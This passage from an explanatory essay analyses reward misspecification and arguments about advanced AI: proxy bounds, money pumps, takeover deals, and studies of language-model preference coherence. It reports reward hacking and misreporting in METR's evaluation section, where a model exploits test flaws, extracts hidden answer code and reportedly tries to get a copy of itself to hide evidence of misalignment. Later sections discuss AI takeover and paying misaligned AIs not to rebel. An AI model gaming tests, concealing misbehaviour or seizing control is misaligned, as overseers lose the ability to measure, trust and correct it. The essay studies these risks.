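Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be much lower than $V_0$. They give the example of an AI that writes software for an electricity company. If it acts at random, it will probably do little damage, because it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted. An agent with that skill and the wrong goal could do far more damage.

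They count a result as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. The threshold can lie anywhere from $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

The result also depends on attainability. An outcome's attainability is roughly the chance, before anyone knows the environment, that the agent will be able to bring that outcome about. Let $p$ be the highest attainability of any outcome. Suppose the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and are also independent of what the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

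$$I(r;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac1p\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big),$$

where $D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac ab+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy, in bits. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits to convey the proxy. If the length may vary, the average length can be only slightly smaller.

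The factor $1/p$ arises because the proxy works like a list of contingency plans. The agent probably can't attain its top choice, so it goes down the list until it finds an outcome it can attain. On average it passes about $1/p$ outcomes. The designer doesn't know where it will stop, so she has to get a large part of that list right.

For example, suppose there are $10^{18}$ possible outcomes, and each environment lets the agent reach a random million of them. One outcome in 2,700 is worth 1 to the designer and the rest are worth 0. She likes the world as it is, so doing nothing leads to a good outcome and $V_0$ is practically 1. An agent with an arbitrary goal would get her about 0.0004 on average. Then $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is about 0.01 and $p$ is $10^{-12}$. If she counts anything below 0.5 as a catastrophe, $D$ is about 2.33, and she has to supply at least 2.3 trillion bits, or about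 290 gigabytes. If $p$ were 1/1,000, the bound would be only about 2,330 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

### The assumptions behind the bound

Real preferences are not independent across outcomes. Someone who likes a world with a thousand songbirds will probably also like one with a thousand and one. Marklund and colleagues allow for some of this in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups of equal value. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are, and a group is more attainable than its individual members. If the agent has an even chance of being able to reach some group, the bound in the example falls below 5 bits.

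The second theorem still assumes that different groups have independent values. Suppose instead that the designer's reward is a weighted sum of ten features that the agent can already measure. If 20 bits are enough to state each weight, 200 bits specify her reward function, no matter how many outcomes there are or how hard each is to attain.

A defender of the theorem could answer that nobody's values are a weighted sum of ten known features. A proxy learned from human choices might also generalize well to familiar outcomes and badly to the strange ones that only a very capable agent can reach. Both points are plausible, but the proof assumes what human preferences are like and how learned proxies generalize. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. The theorem does cover every method of making a fixed proxy from information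 about the designer's wishes, but it doesn't show that real preferences are unpredictable enough for the bound to be large.

The other important assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy before anyone learns the environment. This prevents her from asking the agent to leave things as they are, because the environment determines which outcome that is. In the example with $10^{18}$ outcomes, suppose she could first see where doing nothing would lead. She could identify that outcome in about 60 bits and tell the agent to bring it about. If she and the agent already shared a list of the million attainable outcomes, she would need only about 20 bits. Either message would get her the contemporary value, whereas a proxy chosen in advance needs trillions of bits to do so. She would need more information to do better, but only about outcomes the agent can reach.

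Marklund and colleagues also note that their model differs from current practice, in which developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further learning. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimize an objective while people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

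### Limit how strongly the agent optimizes

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimize a proxy only weakly. It uses the same formula for $p_\beta$, with a default that gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. They assume that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that there is some chance these default policies differ in true value. They prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a β above 0 that together give the designer more than $V_0$.

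The proof is an application of the covariance formula. Take the proxy $\hat r=\eta r+\text{noise}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number and the noise has nothing to do with $r$. The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, so at β = 0 the designer's expected utility rises at the rate

$$\eta\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}_0(U)\big].$$

The variance over the default policies is sometimes positive and never negative, so a small enough increase in β raises the designer's expected utility above $V_0$. If the conditions of the first theorem also hold and the proxy has too few bits, the same proxy leads to catastrophe when the agent optimizes it fully.

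The guaranteed gain may be tiny. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the true values of the default policies have a standard deviation of 0.2, the designer's expected utility rises at first by only 0.004 per unit of β. If there is only one best uninformed policy, such as doing nothing in the numerical example, the agent never departs from it and she gains nothing. The theorem also covers only one well-chosen kind of proxy, so a designer who already has a proxy can't conclude that weakly optimizing it will help her.

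In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a language model close to its original behaviour during later training, or by stopping the training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) studies the effect of optimizing learned proxies more strongly. Either limit gives up some of what the designer could gain. In the four-option example, the best β gets her 0.88, while an agent that always chose option 3 would get her 2.

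### Correct the proxy along the way

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer may avoid this loss by updating the proxy while the agent works. She can correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does, and the agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of or learn about her wishes from its surroundings. In the four-option example, suppose she tests the agent at β = 0.5, discovers option 4 and changes its proxy value to −10. She can then raise β to 2 and expect 1.76 instead of −9.1.

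Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when such corrections are certain to help. In their model, the human observes the world at regular intervals and may change the proxy or switch the agent off. For the proxy, she should always choose the attributes where an increase currently adds the most utility for the resources it uses. In the website example, these are revenue and engagement at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally, so she switches the agent off and keeps a utility of 20.

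The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the agent must be efficient, reducing an attribute only to increase those in the proxy. An inefficient agent might sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for a trivial increase in revenue before the designer's next check, and the only plan with no risk of loss is to switch it off immediately. Second, the agent must change the world slowly relative to how often she checks it, so a faster agent needs more frequent supervision. If the agent can also hold constant every attribute outside the proxy, repeated corrections lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown.

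### When the agent exploits the test

A designer can correct a proxy only if she can distinguish real success from a high score. The research organization METR must make this distinction when it estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The model sometimes exploited a flaw in the test environment or broke the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

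| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the longest informative tasks. The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

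If we treat passing the test as the proxy and solving the task within the rules as the true objective, the model's apparent ability differs by a factor of more than twenty between the two. The comparison involves only one model, so it doesn't show that the designer loses as models improve. It also doesn't show that the model's goal was to pass tests. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

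The evaluation also illustrates a difficulty with continued feedback. If developers correct only the cheating they detect, they may be selecting for models that cheat less or for models that hide it better. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect, and noted that OpenAI avoids training the model's written reasoning to look good, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR therefore warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a cause for concern.

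## Judge arguments about advanced AI that rely on these models

METR measured how one existing model behaved on a fixed set of tasks. Some arguments about advanced AI are predictions of how future systems will behave, based on little more than the assumption that they will be very capable. These arguments use representation theorems, results about games, or theorems that link performance to internal structure. None of these results is enough to establish the conclusion, so we also need to list and check the other premises.

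### The exploitation argument

Steve Omohundro sketched an argument in 2008 that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and Yudkowsky developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes the argument precise, roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off. (This premise uses money-pump arguments.)
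2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So the preferences of advanced AI will satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. (This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.)
5. So advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

The standard money pump exploits a violation of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the apple it started with, three pennies poorer.

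The exploitation argument is meant to show that more capable agents maximize expected utility, but the theorems that compare agents already assume maximization. The theorem for nested options, for example, assumes that an agent picks the best option it has. If the argument were sound, it would support that assumption for advanced AI, but using the theorems to support the argument would be circular.

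Bales objects to the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never risk C for a chance of A, however small the risk. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Each payment lowers its risk of C, so the agent has no certain loss, though its behavior may look foolish. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would behave like this. Someone could try to exploit it with extravagant promises, but the AI would also have to believe that paying this person was the best use of its money.

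We could repair the premise by using a weaker representation theorem that doesn't need continuity, but we could infer less from it about how the agent will behave. Bales thinks we can also reasonably keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that we made it.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that developers and AI systems themselves will work hard to make AI more competent, that competition will add to the pressure, and that this will remove exploitable preferences. Bales points out that similar pressure hasn't removed them from companies. Many boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's preferences are transitive. Companies still use majority voting, presumably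 because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Consistent preferences may be worth less to an AI than they seem. A money pump works only if someone knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Consistency also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or traders who know more than it does. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting someone who could use a cycle in its preferences to take 10 units of utility from it. Removing the cycle is then worth 0.01 units. If the same effort spent on improving its forecasts would gain 0.05 units, its developer should improve the forecasts instead.

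Maximizing expected utility exactly also takes too much computation if an agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI with cyclic preferences may not want to train a successor whose preferences are transitive. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would see as paying for a worse outcome.

### What the conclusion would predict

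Even if both premises were true, the conclusion that an AI maximizes expected utility wouldn't help us predict its behavior unless we knew something about its utility function. We can describe the fruit trader as a maximizer by supposing that it most wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. More generally, if we assign utility 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, it maximizes expected utility by definition. Bales concludes that to make any predictions, we have to put limits on the utility functions an AI might have, and probably on its probabilities as well.

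Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who made a similar criticism in 2018, suggests one such limit, which is to assume that there is some resource, such as money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. The fruit trader's three pennies are then a real loss. This assumption is plausible for many agents, but it concerns what they want and doesn't follow from the axioms.

Bales replaces the original argument with a more modest one. He argues that pressure to be competent will push AI towards behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, mainly in situations that it often meets and where somebody might exploit it. To predict anything important, we then need separate evidence about the AI's goals, for instance from current training methods.

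This version seems right, but it supports fewer comparisons between agents. For example, the theorem for nested options doesn't cover an AI that only roughly maximizes expected utility, so extra options could leave it worse off.

### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) criticizes the exploitation argument on different grounds. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is sure to be no worse and may be better. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't mention trades or losses.

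The disagreement is mostly about completeness. Suppose a farmer can't decide between an orchard and a vineyard. She isn't indifferent, because adding $100 to the orchard wouldn't settle the matter. She owns the orchard and $100, and a trader offers her the vineyard for both. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept. If the trader then offers her the orchard alone for the vineyard, she may accept again, which would leave her with the same orchard and $100 less.

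She can avoid this loss without deciding which property is better, by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, she would refuse the orchard without the $100 after the first swap. But if she had started with only the orchard, she could have swapped it for the vineyard and back again without breaking the rule. No utility function for the three options represents all these choices, because the vineyard would have to be exactly as good as the orchard both with and without the $100.

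Defenders of the exploitation argument have several replies. One is that agents with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that fill in the gaps, so they may come to behave like maximizers. This is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Another is that nobody has described a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. The farmer's rule doesn't answer this challenge, because it only shows that incomplete preferences needn't lead to a guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave.

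*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further than Thornley. It argues that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that developers can build AI tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. A chess program, for example, can compare positions on the board without ranking anything else in the world. Such a tool may be very capable at its task, so developers don't have to build an agent with preferences about everything to get a capable system.

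### The conflict argument

A second argument predicts that an advanced AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity:

1. Advanced AI will be much more capable than people.
2. Its goals will conflict with ours.
3. When two agents have conflicting goals, the more capable one gets its way. (This premise seems to follow from the result that extra ability can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game.)
4. So the AI will get its way.

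The result about zero-sum games is much weaker than the third premise. It compares the same player with and without an ability, not the player with the opponent, so we can't infer from it who wins. In repeated matching pennies, for example, a machine can be vastly larger than its opponent and still gain almost nothing.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) defend a more careful version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. AI systems could surpass people partly because they can exchange information quickly and run many copies of themselves. Their goals could differ from ours because developers specify the wrong goal or because the system learns a different goal from the one specified. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of a catastrophe is unknown, and recommend caution because a catastrophe would be so severe. That recommendation only requires the premises to be plausible.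 But to estimate how likely the AI is to fight and win, we need to know how far its interests oppose ours, how large its advantage is, and whether it would prefer a fight to a deal.

Two sides can want the same resources without playing a zero-sum game. Suppose an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a fight that destroys a fifth of all resources, and the winner takes the rest. If each side's utility equals its share of the original resources, each has an expected utility of 0.4 from fighting. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

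### The price of a deal

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers what people would have to offer a misaligned AI to stop it from rebelling. In its main example, the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, so that its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people must offer it more than half of everything. That would be a terrible deal for people, the AI might not believe the promise, and an AI that owned half the universe could soon be able to take the rest.

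A risk-averse AI would accept less. Let $p$ be the AI's probability of a successful takeover, $q$ its probability that people will pay what they promised, and $x$ the share of all resources they offer. If it gets nothing when a takeover fails or people break their promise, and $u(0)=0$, it prefers the deal when

$$q\,u(x)>p\,u(1).$$

Suppose $p=1/2$ and the AI is sure of payment. If its utility is the square root of its share, a takeover attempt has an expected utility of 1/2, so it accepts any share above 1/4. The table gives the smallest acceptable share for three utility functions:

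| Utility of share $x$ | 50% chance of takeover, certain payment | 90% chance of takeover, certain payment | 50% chance of takeover, 60% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ (risk-seeking) | 71% | 95% | 91% |
| $x$ (risk-neutral) | 50% | 90% | 83% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ (risk-averse) | 25% | 81% | 69% |

The share the AI wants depends on its capability, because greater capability raises $p$. But it depends just as much on the shape of the AI's utility function and on how far it trusts people, and no theorem about capability determines either of these. Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation relies on a balance of power. The middle column supports this for these utility functions, since even the risk-averse AI wants 81% when it has a 90% chance of winning.

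Forethought recommends training AI to have a kind of utility function for which the price stays low even then. The function is $u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. It never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes, so the smallest acceptable payment is about

$$\frac1\alpha\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, an offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day if spread over time, is enough for the AI to prefer payment to attempting a takeover. If the chances are 90% and 95%, about $294 is enough. For an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse, the $394 would rise to about $3.9 million, which people could still afford. But no offer is large enough if the AI thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay.

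Forethought concedes that extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of success, and proposes making deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help people prepare. But too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal a small amount rather than cooperate for a larger, less certain reward. If it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it will steal if its risk aversion, α, is above about 0.07.

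It isn't known whether developers can train such preferences reliably. Forethought admits that current methods are imprecise, but argues that rough risk aversion would be enough because people could pay the AI far more than the minimum. The calculation is therefore best read as a counterexample, showing that an AI can be more likely than not to win a fight, have goals that conflict with ours, maximize expected utility and still prefer a small wage.

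### The selection argument

The third argument infers what an AI must be like inside from how well it performs:

1. Training keeps systems that perform well on some class of tasks.
2. Any system that performs well enough on those tasks has a certain structure. (This premise needs a selection theorem.)
3. So training produces systems with that structure.

*Selection Theorems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, introduced that name for results about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as training or natural selection, will favour in a broad class of environments. It includes the Kelly criterion among them. Suppose agents repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and win as much as they stake if they are right. An agent that maximizes its expected money stakes everything on heads each time. After ten rounds it has about 6.2 times its original money on average, but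 a 99.4% chance of having nothing. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its money stakes a fifth of it on heads each time. After ten rounds it has only about 1.5 times its original money on average, but it never goes bankrupt. Selection over many rounds therefore favours agents that behave as if their utility were the logarithm of money, even though others have more money on average.

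*Selection Theorems* treats coherence arguments as selection theorems too, but says that their hidden assumptions are too strong for real agents. One assumption is that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory of earlier trades. For agents with internal state, the corresponding result is that selection favours strategies that can't do better on one utility function without doing worse on another. The farmer with the orchard is such an agent, because she avoids her loss by remembering what she gave up. People also have internal states, as do many agents trained by reinforcement learning.

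### A world model from performance

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. In their setting, the agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of steps or a choice between two sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

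The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in the goals for which this holds. For any state and act, let $P$ be the true probability that some particular state comes next. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can work out an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with

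$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a series of choices between two goals that it can't both achieve. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. We can ask the agent either to open the gate more than $k$ times in 100 pulls or to open it at most $k$ times, where it has to choose which of the two to attempt before it starts pulling. If a competent agent attempts the first goal when $k$ is below about 70 and the second when $k$ is higher, the gate probably opens on about 70% of pulls. The agent never has to state a probability. The bound gives these results:

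| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.015 |

If the bound holds for long enough goals, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model. But the last row shows that the model's error can be larger than the probability of a rare event, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events. It could do well on long tasks and still be badly wrong about the chance of an unusual accident.

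The theorem needs strong conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage.
- The agent has at least two acts and doesn't choose at random.
- The bound on failures covers goals with more than one step.

The last condition is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next act, but has shown no ability at longer ones, we can't use its choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities. Suppose two acts open a gate with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that always picks the better act would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1.

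Other conditions look less important in practice. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of goals, and in an experiment Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated their competence assumption. But few real environments are fully observed and reversible, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to an AI that trades shares or runs a power station.

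A world model also isn't a utility function. In the theorem, someone else gives the agent its goals, and the proof doesn't assume that the agent is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. We can infer that a general agent's behaviour contains enough information to simulate its environment, but not whether the agent uses that information to plan or what it would do without instructions. The theorem therefore can't provide the conclusion about preferences that the exploitation argument lacks.

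### The preferences of larger language models

If capability leads to maximization, as the exploitation argument claims, stronger AI systems should behave more like maximizers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* on 23 language models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, switching the order to cancel out bias towards the first or second answer. They then fitted a utility function that allowed for some random variation to each model's choices and checked how well it predicted the model's other choices.

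Larger models came closer to satisfying the axioms. They had firmer preferences, and the fitted utility functions predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random within each pair. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable.

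Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities help predict the models' other answers, but a model could still depart from its own ranking in more than a third of cases.

Later studies disagree about how much these results show. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including countries and animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. But the study found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using tests of this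 kind to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

### Whether the preferences extend to new cases

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may fail when the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the 2025 study. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making sets of seven with the original. They kept 100 sets that another model, GPT-5.5, consistently ranked in the intended order. They then paired every version with 30 other outcomes and asked about each pair 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

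The table shows how often all seven versions came out in the right order, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the medium-sized one did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable, and that reasoning seems to matter more than size.

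These scores are much lower than 94.4%, but the test is also much stricter, because one small reversal makes a whole set of seven fail. Each set has six steps from the weakest version to the strongest. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would get all six right about 74% of the time, which matches the best score in the table. The worst score corresponds to about 80% per step. The results therefore don't show that the models lack preferences. They are better evidence against the claim that larger models are always more coherent, since if that were true, even a strict test should have ranked the three sizes in order.

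Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined amounts instead of rankings by asking language models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. They tested models' judgments about someone else's preferences, so the result isn't direct evidence about the models' own preferences. But it matters for AI assistants that estimate a user's utility function and then maximize it.

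### Errors that don't serve any goal

Another way to test for maximization is to look at mistakes. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake each time, while an agent without a stable goal should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their average error into two parts:

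$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always picks the same wrong answer and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent tendency.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, despite similar accuracy, so the increase isn't only because harder questions take longer.

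As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

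On this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the conflict argument is somewhat weaker, because it depends on an opponent that sticks to its plan. But all the language models they tested came out in 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. They also warn that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors disappear. More capable systems might then fail consistently.

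### Why both findings can be true

*Utility Engineering* suggests that stronger models are more coherent, and *The Hot Mess of AI* that they are sometimes less so, but the two studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues looked at whether a model's preferences between outcomes fit together. Hägele and colleagues looked at what share of its errors is random, and this share can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Consider two imaginary models:

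| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The larger model makes smaller errors and gives more consistent answers, but most of the error that remains is random. If utility falls as total error rises, the larger model has higher expected utility. So even when error-incoherence rises with size, a more capable model may still do better on average.

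The length of the task matters too. The preference tests ask for one short answer at a time, while a programming task may need dozens of actions. A model that follows its own ranking 99% of the time looks almost perfectly coherent when its choices are tested one at a time, but it has only a 37% chance of following that ranking for 100 choices in a row. If each departure changes the situation the model faces next, small inconsistencies can lead to very different results.

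A system that corrects its own mistakes could avoid much of this. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If the larger model in the table averaged four answers, its variance would fall to 0.02 and its total error to 0.04. Averaging works for exam questions because a model can answer them repeatedly before anyone acts on the result. It works less well for actions in the world, since many of them can't be undone.
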